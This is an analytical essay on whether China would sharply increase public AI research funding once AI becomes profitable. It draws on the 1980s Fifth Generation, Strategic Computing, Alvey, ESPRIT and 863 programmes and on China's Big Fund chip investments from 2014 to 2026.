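# Government Funding of AI Research Once AI Pays: China's Likely Response and the Race with the United States

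## The question and how governments pay for AI research

Governments have paid for research in artificial intelligence (AI) since the 1950s, at first mostly through grants to universities and military laboratories. In the past decade private companies have overtaken governments. American firms such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google now build the strongest AI models. Chinese firms such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai trail them, hampered by US export controls that restrict the sale of advanced chips and chipmaking tools to China. But the Chinese state owns the country's largest banks and telecoms operators and has a long record of backing chosen industries. If AI starts to add visibly to economic growth, would China, or any other state, sharply raise its public spending on it? And if China did, would the money close the gap with the United States? It might not, because a government can spend heavily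 and still get little if nobody will sell it the chips or if officials pick poor projects.

Public AI spending here means money that a government directs to AI through research budgets, state funds, state banks, state-owned firms, subsidies or purchases. A sharp increase means that this spending rises several-fold within about three years, far faster than the budget as a whole. Tripling in three years takes growth of about 44 percent a year. China's central government plans to raise its science and technology spending by 10 percent in 2026, according to The Star's *China expands tech funding to reinforce innovation ecosystem* (2026), and three years at that pace would add only a third. That budget line took 18 years to quadruple, from 2008 to 2026. AI spending could still jump within a slowly growing science budget if officials take money from other fields. They do shift money this way, and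 the 2026 plan raises spending on basic research by 16.3 percent while cutting applied research by 13.3 percent.

### Why AI research money is mostly money for computing

A language model is a mathematical function with billions or trillions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. During training, a computer feeds the model text, measures how badly the model predicts each next word, and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this over trillions of words. Larger models trained on more text have generally performed better, but they also require more arithmetic. Training a frontier model, one at or near the best general capability of its time, therefore takes thousands of specialised chips running together for weeks or months.

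That final run is the smaller part of the cost. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing capacity ("compute") for research and development (R&D) in 2024, and that about a tenth of it went to the final training of released models. The rest paid for experiments, artificial training data and models that were never released. Denain and Wu also derived shares of about 23 percent for MiniMax and 12 percent for Z.ai, two Chinese developers, from the companies' stock-market filings. These rough estimates cover three companies and depend on assumed chip prices and utilisation rates, but they would have to be very wrong for the final run to be the main cost.

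In the first half of 2025, Z.ai spent $183 million on research compute and $72 million on staff, out of total expenses of $312 million, according to the research group Epoch AI. So a ministry that wants to fund frontier research has to pay, directly or indirectly, for chips, data centres and electricity. MiniMax has no training clusters of its own, and all of Z.ai's five largest suppliers in 2025 were cloud providers, according to ChinaTalk's *Zhipu and MiniMax IPO* (Zhipu is Z.ai's Chinese name). A state can therefore help both firms without giving them grants by making rented compute cheaper.

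### Why states pay, and when

A standard economic argument for public research funding is that firms cannot keep all the benefits of the discoveries they pay for, because rivals can read the paper, hire the engineer or take the product apart. A firm that considers only its own profit will therefore do less research than would be worthwhile for society. *Photons = Tokens* (2026) traces this argument to the economist Kenneth Arrow's 1962 work and extends it to public provision of AI compute. High upfront costs make the problem worse, since the pioneer bears them and the imitator largely doesn't. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, accounts for the benefits firms fail to capture with an "R&D wedge", a deduction from the productivity of research spending.

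Denain and Wu point out that in AI, a competitor who learns from the leaders which ideas work can skip much of the experimenting. Anthropic says that MiniMax extracted over 13 million exchanges from its Claude models to use as training data.

The argument justifies some public funding at all times, but it is a much weaker reason to increase that funding once AI is profitable. When profits are in sight, firms can capture more of the gain from applied work and need less help with it. The case for subsidy stays strong mainly for basic research, whose value nobody knows in advance. Spillovers also cross borders, so a country that trails can let the leader pay for the failed experiments. This is a reason for China to spend less on some kinds of research.

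There are four competing explanations for what governments actually do. The simplest, visible returns, is that officials see a technology raise output, profits or exports and invest public money in it. For AI, this would mean that spending follows the economic evidence after a budget cycle or two, goes largely to spreading systems that already work, and rises with or without a foreign rival. *AI and the Economy* (2026) describes one mechanism, in which AI raises production and incomes, tax receipts grow without a rise in tax rates, and the government can afford more public goods, including scientific research. But public goods also include transport, education, health and defence, and the government could spend the whole gain on those.

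A threat can lead a state to spend on a technology years before it earns anything, either because a rival is ahead or because the state has lost access to a supplier. In *The Promise and Pitfalls of Government Guidance Funds in China*, Wei, Ang and Jia (2023) attribute Xi Jinping's push for home-grown core technology to competition with the United States and American technological blockades. If threat drives AI funding, spending should jump after new export controls or foreign breakthroughs, and money should go to whatever the rival can withhold, especially chips. Threat and returns are hard to tell apart by timing alone, because an American success such as ChatGPT shows both that AI is valuable and that the United States is ahead. Where the money goes is a better clue, because a state seeking returns has little reason to build an expensive domestic copy of a chip it can import, unless it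 also fears being cut off.

The substitution explanation holds that governments hold back where private investors already pay and fund what those investors neglect. If it is right, commercial success could even lower the state's share. Chinese technology and telecoms companies were on course to invest 490 billion yuan in AI in 2025, roughly 58 percent more than the year before, according to Renmin University research cited in China Banking News' *How China plans to fund its quest for AI dominance* (2025). A government that behaves as this explanation predicts would leave models and applications to the firms and pay for basic research, chipmaking tools and perhaps poorer provinces. China is not a clean test, though, because the 490 billion yuan includes investment by the three big telecoms operators, which the state controls.

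The fourth explanation is ability to pay, which covers debt, growth and administrative capacity. Revenue in China's main public budget fell by 1.7 percent in 2025, according to the Ministry of Finance's *Report on the Execution of the Central and Local Budgets for 2025* (2026). MERICS's *China's 2026 budget prioritizes technology, reveals stretched public finances* (2026) calculates that the deficit has grown by 14 percent a year since 2019 and that interest takes almost a fifth of central spending. MERICS doubts that further rises are sustainable. Wei and colleagues blame the disappointing record of many state investment funds on a lack of good private partners, turnover among local leaders and the difficulty of judging results, problems that a larger budget would not fix. For AI, limited ability to pay implies a ceiling on funding and probably a drift towards channels outside the budget.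 In 2025 Beijing issued 500 billion yuan of special bonds to strengthen the capital of large state banks, so that they could lend more. This explanation has limits, because a strained government can still favour one item at the expense of others, as the planned 10 percent rise for science suggests.

### The channels of public money

Public money reaches AI by at least seven routes, and most of them bypass the science budget.

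- Research budgets pay for universities, state institutes and national laboratories, through grants and core funding.
- Guidance funds are Chinese government investment funds that buy stakes in firms in chosen sectors, often through sub-funds under private managers. The government sponsor commonly aims to supply 20 to 30 percent of the capital and to raise the rest from others, according to CSET's *Chinese Government Guidance Funds*, a study from a Georgetown University research centre. Unlike a grant, the money can come back when the fund sells its shares.
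- State banks lend to technology firms. China's smaller ones owed 3.27 trillion yuan at the end of 2024, by China Banking News's account, 21 percent more than a year earlier, though that total covers all lenders. The public cost of a state bank's loan is the discount on the interest plus any loss, far below its face value.
- State-owned telecoms operators build data centres and rent out the capacity. In the accounts this is corporate capital expenditure ("capex"), and no ministry's budget contains it.
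- Computing vouchers cover part of a firm's bill for rented compute, usually at the expense of a local government.
- Tax relief lets firms deduct research costs from taxable profit, sometimes at more than their face value. The treasury forgoes revenue and pays nothing out.
- Purchases give developers customers. Telecoms companies accounted for 13.6 percent of the revenue that Zhipu earned from installing models on clients' own premises in the first nine months of 2025, and other public-sector clients for a further 29.4 percent, ChinaTalk found in the firm's prospectus.

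### Committed money, spent money and double counting

A fund's announced size is a target for future years. CSET counted 1,741 guidance funds in early 2020, which had a combined target of 11 trillion yuan and had raised 4.76 trillion. Wei and colleagues found that by 2021 only 26 percent of the funds had reached their target and only about a third had made even one investment. Capital that backers have committed may therefore not have reached firms.

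Adding up the announced sizes of China's state funds can count the same money more than once. The national AI fund has 60.06 billion yuan to invest over 13 years, but 60 billion of that came from the third phase of the Big Fund, the state fund for chips, according to TMTPost's *China's National AI Fund Signals Strategic Shift* (2025). The third phase has capital of 344 billion yuan. Six state banks pledged 114 billion of it, and the four largest have ten years to pay in their shares, according to China Daily (2024). Adding the AI fund, the chip fund and the banks' pledges gives 518 billion yuan for a pool of 344 billion. Spread evenly over 13 years, the AI fund comes to less than 5 billion yuan a year.

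If the fund puts 1 billion yuan into a firm that spends it on servers, the firm reports 1 billion yuan of capex. If its engineers use the servers for research, part of the cost may also enter the national R&D statistics, which cover money actually spent on research by all organisations. The same state money could then be counted as committed capital, capex and research spending, in different years. Adding a research budget to these figures makes the total even less meaningful, because a budget is an annual flow and a fund's capital is a stock that covers a decade or more.

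Official figures for Chinese science spending also differ by whose spending they count, and the largest of the three is about ten times the smallest. The central government's own science budget was 387.7 billion yuan in 2025. All levels of government together spent 1.32 trillion yuan, two-thirds of it local money. National R&D spending, which includes firms, reached 3.93 trillion yuan (about $585 billion), as Xinhua reported in *China's R&D spending up 8.2 pct in 2025* (2026). The statisticians' figure for central science spending, 447.3 billion yuan, is higher than the central budget figure, probably because they add science money listed under other budget headings. Such money made up 8.9 percent of all government science spending in 2024, according to the National Bureau of Statistics' *Communiqué on National Expenditures on Science and Technology in 2024* (2025).

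Firms carry out 77.4 percent of China's R&D, a share that includes state-owned firms and counts the research whoever pays for it. Universities, government institutes and other bodies outside business spent about 890 billion yuan on R&D in 2025, according to figures in the National Bureau of Statistics' *2025年全国科技经费投入统计公报* (2026). That is some 430 billion less than governments spent on science, so at least that much public money either went to firms or paid for things that the Bureau does not class as R&D. The Bureau publishes no separate figure for AI. China Banking News labels the whole 2025 government science budget of 1.24 trillion yuan "Government spending on AI", which greatly overstates AI spending because the budget covers every field of science.

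### Crowding in and crowding out

Public funding can attract private investment to a field, which is called crowding in, or displace it, which is called crowding out. Biomedicine is the usual example of crowding in. Public grants pay for early research, and private investors later pay to turn the results into medicines, a pattern that *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) sums up as public risk and private reward. Guidance funds are designed to have the same effect. If the state supplies 20 to 30 percent of a fund, each yuan it puts in should bring in 2.3 to 4 yuan from others. In China, though, those others may be state banks or state-owned companies, in which case much of the apparently private money is public.

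Evidence of crowding out is just as hard to interpret. State-owned institutions invested directly in about one in three Chinese start-ups between 2019 and 2023, according to KrASIA's *Beneath the bureaucracy*, which draws on data from the advisory firm Lighthouse Capital, and state-backed funds in Beijing and Shanghai now lead investment in AI, which dollar funds used to dominate. The state may have pushed private investors aside, or they may have been leaving anyway, as Chinese equity investment as a whole fell for four years in a row up to 2024. The state's share would look the same in either case, so telling them apart requires an estimate of what private investors would otherwise have done.

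State purchases of compute can also crowd out private firms more directly. If export controls fix the number of advanced chips that China can obtain, a state programme that buys them takes them from Chinese firms and raises prices without adding capacity. Experienced AI researchers are similarly scarce in the short run. More funding can add power stations and domestic chip factories, but this takes years.

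## Japan's Fifth Generation computers and the answers to it, 1982 to 1993

In October 1981 Japan announced a ten-year national programme to build computers that could reason. Within 28 months the United States, Britain and the European Community had all committed money to programmes of their own. This is the closest precedent for how governments respond when a rival spends on AI. It is weaker evidence of how they respond to AI profits, because AI had earned very little by 1981.

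### What Japan set out to build

The Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) had spent decades helping Japanese firms catch up with foreign ones. By the late 1970s Japan's computer technology was close to the best abroad, and MITI wanted a project that would go further. A committee planned it from 1979 to 1981 in more than a hundred meetings, according to an account by the computer scientist Koichi Furukawa relayed in Kahaner (1993), *Fifth Generation Computer System (FGCS) summary*.

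The Japanese planners wanted a computer that would derive new conclusions from stored facts and rules, whereas an ordinary computer works through a list of instructions. Given the facts that Ann is Bob's mother and Bob is Carl's father, and a rule that defines a grandmother, it would work out that Ann is Carl's grandmother. Programmers write such facts and rules in logic programming languages, of which Prolog was the best known. The target was a prototype with about a thousand processors that would follow different chains of inference at the same time and together make between 100 million and 1 billion logical inferences per second. The planners called it a fifth-generation computer because they counted machines built with vacuum tubes as the first generation and those built with the newest large-scale chips as the fourth.

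MITI set up a research institute, ICOT, with private companies in 1982 and paid for the research. It spent about 8 billion yen in the first three years, 22 billion in the next four, 21 billion from 1989 to 1991 and 3.6 billion in 1992, after extending the project by a year. Annual spending rose from under 3 billion yen to about 7 billion before it halved. Ishikawa (1993), in *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project*, puts the total at 54.15 billion yen, or $416.54 million (about $38 million a year), and the staff at around 100 young engineers.

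Such a small programme caused alarm because of what Japanese firms had already achieved in other industries. The American computer designer Gordon Bell dated the start of "deep and continuing concern" about American competitiveness in chips and computers to the October 1981 announcement. Bell (1985), in *Microelectronic Competitiveness*, pointed out that the Japanese had already proved themselves as engineers and manufacturers of everything from cameras to houses. In 1983 Edward Feigenbaum and Pamela McCorduck published *The Fifth Generation*, which argued that Japan was about to take over AI, an American invention. Feigenbaum, an AI researcher long funded by the US Department of Defense, recommended its research agency, DARPA, as part of the answer.

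### Strategic Computing and MCC

DARPA responded with the Strategic Computing Initiative. *Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002) puts its cost at an extra $1 billion between 1983 and 1993, more than DARPA's computing office had spent in its first two decades. The plan covered chips, new computer designs and AI software together. Three military projects would use the results: a self-driving vehicle, an electronic assistant for fighter pilots and a system to help naval commanders manage a battle.

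The officials who asked for the money did not believe in the Japanese threat. Robert Cooper, DARPA's director, and Robert Kahn, who ran its computing office, had both gone to Japan to look and had come back convinced that the Japanese were far behind and heading in the wrong direction. Cooper used the threat anyway. "We trundled out the Japanese as the arch-enemies," he told Roland and Shiman. The tactic worked on Congress, where Anthony Battista, a senior aide, reminded Cooper of what Japan had done to the American car industry and urged him to spend more than the $50 million he had requested for the first year. President Reagan signed the appropriation on 8 December 1983.

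Cooper and his colleagues promoted the programme to the Pentagon as a source of weapons and to the universities as a source of research money. Roland and Shiman also trace the programme to Reagan's military build-up and to Kahn's belief that the technology was ready. Fear of Japan therefore explains why Congress funded the programme, but it explains much less about why DARPA requested the money.

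Ten competing American companies meanwhile founded a joint research venture, the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC), in 1983, according to *A review of progress at MCC* (Fischetti, 1986). William Norris, the head of the computer maker Control Data, led the effort. He campaigned hard against Japan and even proposed banning Japanese graduate students from American universities (Multinational Monitor, 1984). By 1985 MCC had 21 members and a research budget approaching $70 million a year, well above the average for the Fifth Generation. Members paid in return for a three-year head start in using the results, according to the interview *Cooperation is key*. Congress helped with a 1984 law that cut the antitrust liability of such ventures to a third of the normal level, at no cost to the Treasury.

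Norris told the Los Angeles Times (1986) that he had worked on MCC "long before the Japanese appeared on the horizon as a threat". Like Kahn's plans at DARPA, MCC was an older project that gained backers when they came to fear Japanese competition. Fischetti found that by March 1986 MCC no longer listed beating Japan among its objectives.

### Alvey and ESPRIT

The British government set up a committee in 1982 under John Alvey, a research manager at British Telecom. *UK response to the 'fifth generation'* (Alvey, 1983) describes the committee as a response to the Japanese programme. The committee reported in October 1982, and the industry secretary, Patrick Jenkin, announced the Alvey Programme on 28 April 1983, 18 months after Japan announced its programme.

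The programme would cost £350 million over five years, according to Hansard (1983), the record of debates in Parliament. Universities would do £50 million of the research, all of it publicly funded. Companies would do the other £300 million and pay half, so the government would pay about £200 million in total. The committee had wanted the state to pay 90 percent of the cost of some industrial projects, but Jenkin refused because he thought firms with little of their own money at stake would neglect the market. Of the four research areas, only "intelligent knowledge-based systems" was AI in the strict sense. The others were software engineering, advanced chips and the interface between people and machines.

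Jenkin also said the money would not add to the existing allocations of the three departments that supplied it. Alvey was therefore largely a reallocation, whereas Strategic Computing added new money to DARPA's existing computing budget. By July 1985 the government had allocated £133 million of its £200 million to 192 projects (Hansard, 1985).

Ministers gave the threat of overseas competition as the reason for the programme. The opposition spokesman, John Garrett, wanted more spending for much the same reason and warned of an information technology trade deficit of at least £1 billion by 1990. Neither side cited profits that British firms had made from AI. The threat and the economic motive are hard to separate here, since ministers feared losing a market.

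The European Community moved from a trial to a full programme even faster. ESPRIT, a programme for joint research by European companies, universities and institutes, began with a pilot phase in 1983. The Community capped its support for that year at 11.5 million ECU, the accounting unit that preceded the euro, according to an article in the archive of CVCE, a centre for the study of European integration. Researchers and firms submitted some 200 proposals, which would have cost 580 million ECU. On 28 February 1984 ministers approved a five-year programme of 1,500 million ECU, half of it from the Community, as Hansard (1984) reports. The Community's share averaged 150 million ECU a year, 13 times the pilot's small cap.

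AI was again only one part, called advanced information processing, alongside microelectronics and software. In a Commons debate in March 1984, a speaker said rivals America and Japan were both trying to widen their lead. He put Japan's spending on the Fifth Generation at about £200 million, roughly what Britain alone was putting into Alvey.

### China's 863 Programme

China was responding to an American weapons programme. In March 1983 Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, a planned shield against nuclear missiles that the press called Star Wars. Chinese scientists discussed it and the future of their own space industry at a symposium in Hebei province, according to China Daily's *Program's origin began at symposium in Hebei*. One of them, Ren Xinmin, argued that China must have its own crewed space programme or fall further behind. Europe added a second example in 1985 with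 Eureka, a scheme for joint high-technology projects separate from ESPRIT.

In March 1986 four scientists, Wang Daheng, Wang Ganchang, Yang Jiachi and Chen Fangyun, wrote to Deng Xiaoping, China's leader, proposing that China invest in strategically important technology. Deng personally approved a national programme, named 863 after the year and month of the letter. China's Ministry of Science and Technology says in *National High-tech R&D Program (863 Program)* that the programme was meant to meet the challenge of a "new technology revolution and competition". The scientists wrote because they feared that China would miss a technology altogether, not to build on an industry that already made money.

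The programme was much broader than its Western and Japanese counterparts, and intelligent computers were only one theme within information technology. When the government renewed the programme in 2001, the ministry listed six civilian fields: information technology, biotechnology and farming, new materials, manufacturing and automation, energy, and the environment. AI was not a separate field. The ministry's account gives no budget, and even a reliable total would be a poor guide to AI spending because the programme also paid for maglev trains and crop research. There is good evidence that China created a channel for funding AI in 1986, but not that it sharply increased its AI spending that year.

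Panels of experts made the technical decisions, under committees that supervised whole fields. Deng's approval gave the programme political protection that the Western ones lacked. The government renewed it in 2001, after three Five-Year Plans (China's national planning documents), and merged it into a larger research programme only in 2016.

| Programme | Decision | Planned length | Public money | What set it off |
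|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fifth Generation (Japan) | 1982 | 10 years, later 11 | About 54 billion yen ($417 million) | Wish to lead in computing after catching up |
| MCC (United States) | January 1983 | Open-ended | Antitrust relief; members paid for the research | Fear of Japan, behind an older plan |
| Alvey (Britain) | April 1983 | 5 years | About £200 million of £350 million | Fear of losing markets |
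| Strategic Computing (United States) | December 1983 | 10 years | About $1 billion | Military build-up; fear of Japan in Congress |
| ESPRIT (European Community) | February 1984 | 5 years | 750 million of 1,500 million ECU | Fear of Japan and the United States |
| 863 (China) | March 1986 | Renewed until 2016 | No total in the ministry's account | Star Wars and fear of falling behind |

### What the money bought

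The Japanese engineers designed a parallel logic language and an operating system, and built several prototype computers with many processors. The German computer scientist Wolfgang Bibel, who assessed the project as it ended, praised it for showing that logic could serve as a single framework for both hardware and software. Bibel (1992), in *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project*, also credited the team with enormous gains from parallel processing. The final machine's speed is harder to judge. Furukawa's figures imply that one of its processor boards made roughly 0.2 million inferences per second. A thousand boards would then have managed about 200 million if all were fully busy, near the bottom of the target range.

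Few people outside the project could use the results, because the software ran properly only on ICOT's special machines. MITI therefore paid for a two-year follow-on project, starting in 1993, to adapt it to ordinary Unix computers. The Asia Business Daily's *1980s Japan 5th Generation Computer Project* calls the original project a disastrous failure whose products found no buyers even in Japan. Nakamura and Shibuya (1996), in *Japan's technology policy*, argue that stronger Japanese industry was never the goal, and that MITI was paying for basic research to benefit the international community. Some evidence suggests this is more than an excuse made after the fact. By Furukawa's account, the planners were already discussing a move from catching up to contributing to science between 1979 and 1981, and MITI invited foreign institutes to take part from the start. Even so, the technical bet failed,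 since logic machines did not become the basis of later computing.

Roland and Shiman conclude that Strategic Computing also missed its main goal, the machine intelligence it had promised. They contrast it with Apollo, whose engineers had the components in hand or within reach, while DARPA had planned how to connect components that nobody had yet invented. In 1984 Frederick Brooks and Robert Everett, members of a Pentagon advisory panel, had doubted that AI was ready. Brooks feared that the programme would waste "a generation of our brightest young scientists" on unripe problems. He recommended powerful microcomputers instead, which the market was already improving.

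Parts of the programme did well. By 1987 a naval planning system did in 90 minutes what usually took staff 15 hours, and researchers at Carnegie Mellon University had a speech recogniser that handled 1,000 words with 95 percent accuracy, though not yet in real time. Parallel computers advanced fastest. DARPA estimated in 1988 that it had helped train 120 master's graduates and 100 PhDs. It also gave researchers wider access to the ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet. In *Billion-buck voyage into unknown*, Jonathan Bowen objects that Tim Berners-Lee built the World Wide Web in the same years with almost no funding, and wonders what would have happened if the money had gone to networks.

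Brian Oakley, who directed the Alvey Programme, concedes in *Look Back in Alvey* that its impact was less than optimal and that research support alone cannot create a high-technology industry. He still credits it with closer work between companies and universities and a pool of highly skilled people. Stansell adds in *Alvey Provides Model for Collaboration* that it drew leading scientists back to Britain. These benefits are real, but nobody knows how many of the same people would have trained or returned without the programmes, and a government that mainly wanted more computer scientists could have paid for them directly.

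Disappointment affected funding differently from country to country. MITI halved its spending in the project's last year and limited the follow-on project to spreading the results. In the United States, DARPA kept spending under the Strategic Computing budget heading, but in the late 1980s it moved the money from machine intelligence to high-performance computing for scientific problems. Jacob Schwartz, who took over the computing office in 1987, thought that DARPA's budget was too small to push a technology forward and that the agency should follow trends already under way. An IBM executive had told him IBM spent $1 billion a year just to keep up with Japan in mainframes, as much as Strategic Computing spent in a decade. Congress never asked DARPA to account for the money. Roland and Shiman nonetheless judge that DARPA probably spent it as effectively as any government research programme.

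Stansell reported in *U.K. Panel Seeks $1.5 Billion to Extend Alvey Computer Project* that a British committee had asked for $1.5 billion to build on Alvey, but no British programme of that size followed. The British government spent a year resisting the European Community's plans for more joint research. It lost, and ESPRIT's second phase came to $4 billion, including industry's share, according to The Scientist's *Esprit Funds 2nd Phase of Work*. The European Commission (1994) sought 1,911 million ECU for information technology research up to 1998 in its proposal for the next programme, although Japan had by then closed the Fifth Generation project, which had first alarmed Europe.

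## China's chip funds, 2014 to 2026

In 2014 China's government created the China Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, known as the Big Fund. It started with 138.7 billion yuan ($21.8 billion), about fifty times what Japan spent on the Fifth Generation project. Beijing renewed it with more money in 2019 and again in 2024, while the United States and its allies tightened their export controls. The fund therefore shows how China spends on a technology it considers valuable and cannot freely buy.

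### Three phases and who paid

CITIC Securities, a Chinese broker, puts the 2019 phase at 204.1 billion yuan. The 2024 phase has 344 billion, slightly more than the first two together. Most of the 2014 money came from the Finance Ministry and the China Development Bank, a state bank that lends for national projects, according to Wang's *Why China's AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy*. TechNode (2024) reported that the 2024 phase has 19 shareholders. The ministry holds 17.4 percent (60 billion yuan) and the China Development Bank's investment arm 10.5 percent (36 billion). The six state banks pledged 33.1 percent, according to MNI's *China Establishes National Fund For Integrated Circuit* (2024). CITIC Securities reports that companies owned by Beijing, Shanghai, Shenzhen, Guangzhou and Guangdong province hold 27.6 percent. The ministry is the largest shareholder, but more than 80 percent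 of the capital comes from others, mostly state banks and local state firms.

Yearly spending may have grown less than these totals suggest. The 2014 phase ran until 2019, averaging about 28 billion yuan a year. The 2024 phase would average 69 billion a year if it invested over five years, but only 34 billion over ten, which is how long its four largest bank shareholders have to pay in their money.

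Wang credits the 2014 phase with backing companies that now lead the industry, including Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), a foundry, which makes chips to other firms' designs, the memory maker YMTC, and the toolmakers Naura and Piotech. Officials designed the 2019 phase to fix weak links in the supply chain, according to MERICS's 2025 study *China's drive toward self-reliance in artificial intelligence*. In practice, both phases put large sums into factories, probably because factories cost more than anything else in the industry. Wang says the 2024 phase aims at AI chips and chipmaking equipment. It has been slow to start. In August 2026, more than two years after its registration, *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues) still called it "recently activated".

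### Why chips get the most support

MERICS compares state support for three layers of AI: chips, the software frameworks developers use to build models, and the models and applications. Chips get by far the most. Beijing leaves frameworks largely to big technology companies such as Huawei and Baidu, and models and applications get much less direct help. The most notable subsidy for model developers is the local computing voucher, which typically covers 20 to 50 percent of a start-up's computing bill.

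MERICS gives two main reasons, cost and export controls. A chip factory needs huge sums years before it sells anything, whereas chip designers and model developers can start with far less. Export controls cover chips but not the leading frameworks, PyTorch and TensorFlow, because anyone can download them. Chinese model developers have also drawn on published foreign research and had ample private funding.

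Beijing put most of its money into chips, the layer where China was furthest behind. A government that only followed visible returns would have favoured models and applications, where Chinese firms were already close to the Americans. Beijing's choice fits the threat explanation, because foreign governments can withhold chips. It also fits the substitution explanation, because private investors were less willing to pay for factories.

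### Shocks or a schedule?

Wang presents both renewals as responses to AI breakthroughs. The 2019 phase followed AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the world's best Go players in 2016 and 2017, and the 2024 phase followed ChatGPT. But the phases began five years apart, and the second started as the first ended, which suggests a schedule. DIGITIMES's *China's Big Fund* (2026) lists the fund's targets as 40 percent self-sufficiency in chips in 2020 and 70 percent in 2025. The 2020 target must have been set before 2020, so officials were planning for the mid-2020s before ChatGPT existed and before Washington's broad controls on AI chips.

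AlphaGo is a weak explanation for the chip fund's 2019 phase. Beijing published a national AI plan in 2017, within months of AlphaGo's second match, but didn't renew the chip fund until two years later. The United States blacklisted Huawei, China's largest telecoms equipment maker, in 2019, only months before the fund had collected its 204 billion yuan. Planning had probably begun before that, though the blacklisting may have made investors more willing.

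The timing of the 2024 phase does not show whether it was a response to AI, to export controls or to both. Washington imposed its first broad controls on AI chips in October 2022 and OpenAI released ChatGPT the next month, about a year and a half before the fund registered its new capital on 24 May 2024. Caixin's *China Piles $47.5 Billion Into ‘Big Fund III’ to Boost Chip Development* (2024) linked the new money to the technology race with the United States. Fortune (2024) suggested two motives, American efforts to hold back Chinese chipmaking and local chipmakers' recent successes. Both accounts are press interpretations, not evidence of what officials intended.

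The size of each phase gives a rough way to separate planned growth from reaction. The 2019 phase was 47 percent larger than the first. Another 47 percent increase would have made the 2024 phase about 300 billion yuan, but it was 344 billion, about 44 billion above trend. One earlier increase is weak evidence of a trend, and a slowing economy might have justified a smaller rise, in which case the reaction was larger. Still, a rise of 69 percent in five years equals about 37 percent in three, far below the several-fold jump that counts as a sharp increase here.

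Beijing reacted faster when it could use money it had already committed. In January 2025, days after Washington tightened chip controls again, two ministries set up the national AI fund with money from the chip fund's 2024 phase. In response to the controls, Beijing redirected existing money towards AI but added almost no new money.

### From the fund to the factory

The Big Fund usually buys shares, often in a subsidiary that a chipmaker creates to run a new factory. Local governments invest through their own vehicles, and the money goes toward the factory's buildings and machines.

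The Big Fund gave up one such holding in June 2026, when it exchanged its stake in SMIC's Beijing subsidiary, founded in 2013, for shares in SMIC itself. The fund and four other investors owned 49 percent of the subsidiary, and SMIC gave them 547 million new shares worth 40.6 billion yuan for it, according to Cao (2026), *China’s Big Fund becomes SMIC’s third-largest shareholder after record buyout*. SMIC is a listed company, so its shares are easier to sell than a stake in a subsidiary. A consultant told Cao that SMIC wanted to ease its shortage of capacity, but the exchange itself did not add any machines.

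Cities have sometimes taken larger risks than the central government. Hefei, a provincial capital, invested 10 million yuan in the memory maker ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT) in 2016, when the firm had no products or customers, according to City News Service's *China Industrial Support Turns to Equity Investment From Cash Splash*. The city bought shares instead of giving grants, so it shared the losses and later the gains. CXMT listed on the Shanghai stock exchange in July 2026 and raised 57.92 billion yuan, according to Global Times' *China’s CXMT to invest 18b yuan in DRAM R&D and testing capacity*. Private firms also invest, and MERICS notes that Huawei's investment arm often does so alongside a Shenzhen state fund.

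The Big Fund's money reaches Chinese toolmakers through the shares it buys in them and through the factories it finances, which buy their machines. Goujon and colleagues calculate that sales in China by the top five Chinese toolmakers grew by 36 percent a year from mid-2024 to early 2026, while those of the top five foreign suppliers shrank by 3 percent a year. Foreign firms still held about three-quarters of the market. Soha reports in *Trung Quốc công bố "Trái tim" của máy quang khắc EUV* that Bernstein analysts expect the Chinese share to rise from 28 percent in 2026 to 52 percent by 2028.

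Export controls have helped these toolmakers find customers. After Washington blacklisted YMTC in 2022, the firm turned to local suppliers, which reportedly now provide more than half of its tools. YMTC could do this more easily than SMIC because Chinese toolmakers are weakest in lithography, the step that uses light to print circuit patterns on a silicon wafer, and YMTC's kind of memory depends less on it.

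### Successes and failures

China's clearest gains are in older types of chip. Its share of world production of these rose from about 17 percent in 2015 to 40 percent in 2025, according to Goujon and colleagues. The Big Fund was one of several causes, along with other subsidies and demand from carmakers and electronics firms.

SMIC has become the only Chinese foundry that makes 7-nanometre-class chips, a manufacturing generation well behind the latest from Taiwan's TSMC. Its quarterly revenue first passed $3 billion in the second quarter of 2026, which James (2026), in *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices*, attributes partly to sanctions that gave it a captive market. In the third quarter, revenue reached $3.19 billion and its factories ran at 97.3 percent of capacity, according to The Standard's *SMIC Q3 net profit surges 123pc to US$428.4m*. Most of that revenue did not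 come from AI chips, and consumer electronics alone accounted for 40.6 percent.

CXMT made a profit of 132 billion yuan in the first nine months of 2026, after losing 5.28 billion in the same months of 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* (2026). That profit nearly equals the size of the Big Fund's 2014 phase. Much of it came from good timing, because foreign memory makers had shifted capacity to AI memory, which made ordinary memory scarce and drove up its price. CXMT could benefit only because Hefei and other investors had financed its factories years before the shortage.

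There were also large failures. Tsinghua Unigroup, one of China's best-known chip companies, collapsed despite state backing, and Fortune mentions corruption scandals in earlier efforts to build the industry. SwaySure, a memory firm that started in Shenzhen in 2022 with state investment, was still building its production line in late 2026. Beijing enlarged the Big Fund in 2024 despite such setbacks, whereas Japan wound down the Fifth Generation project. Share ownership may partly explain Beijing's persistence, since gains on a few companies can cover losses on many others. A stronger reason was that Beijing could not be sure of buying the chips abroad.

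### How many AI chips, and how good

Huawei sells most of China's home-made AI processors, under the name Ascend. In 2024 it sold 200,000 AI chips, while Nvidia sold more than a million of its H20, a chip whose performance it reduced to comply with export controls. By September 2026 Huawei's chairman, Eric Xu, said that Ascend outsold Nvidia in China, though he conceded that Nvidia's share is hard to measure and that Huawei cannot make enough chips even for Chinese customers, as ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* reports. *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China’s AI chip market* (Deng, 2026) also describes a shift from Nvidia to Huawei and Cambricon, a Chinese chip designer. The shift reflects policy as well as quality, because Chinese officials have pressed companies to buy local chips.

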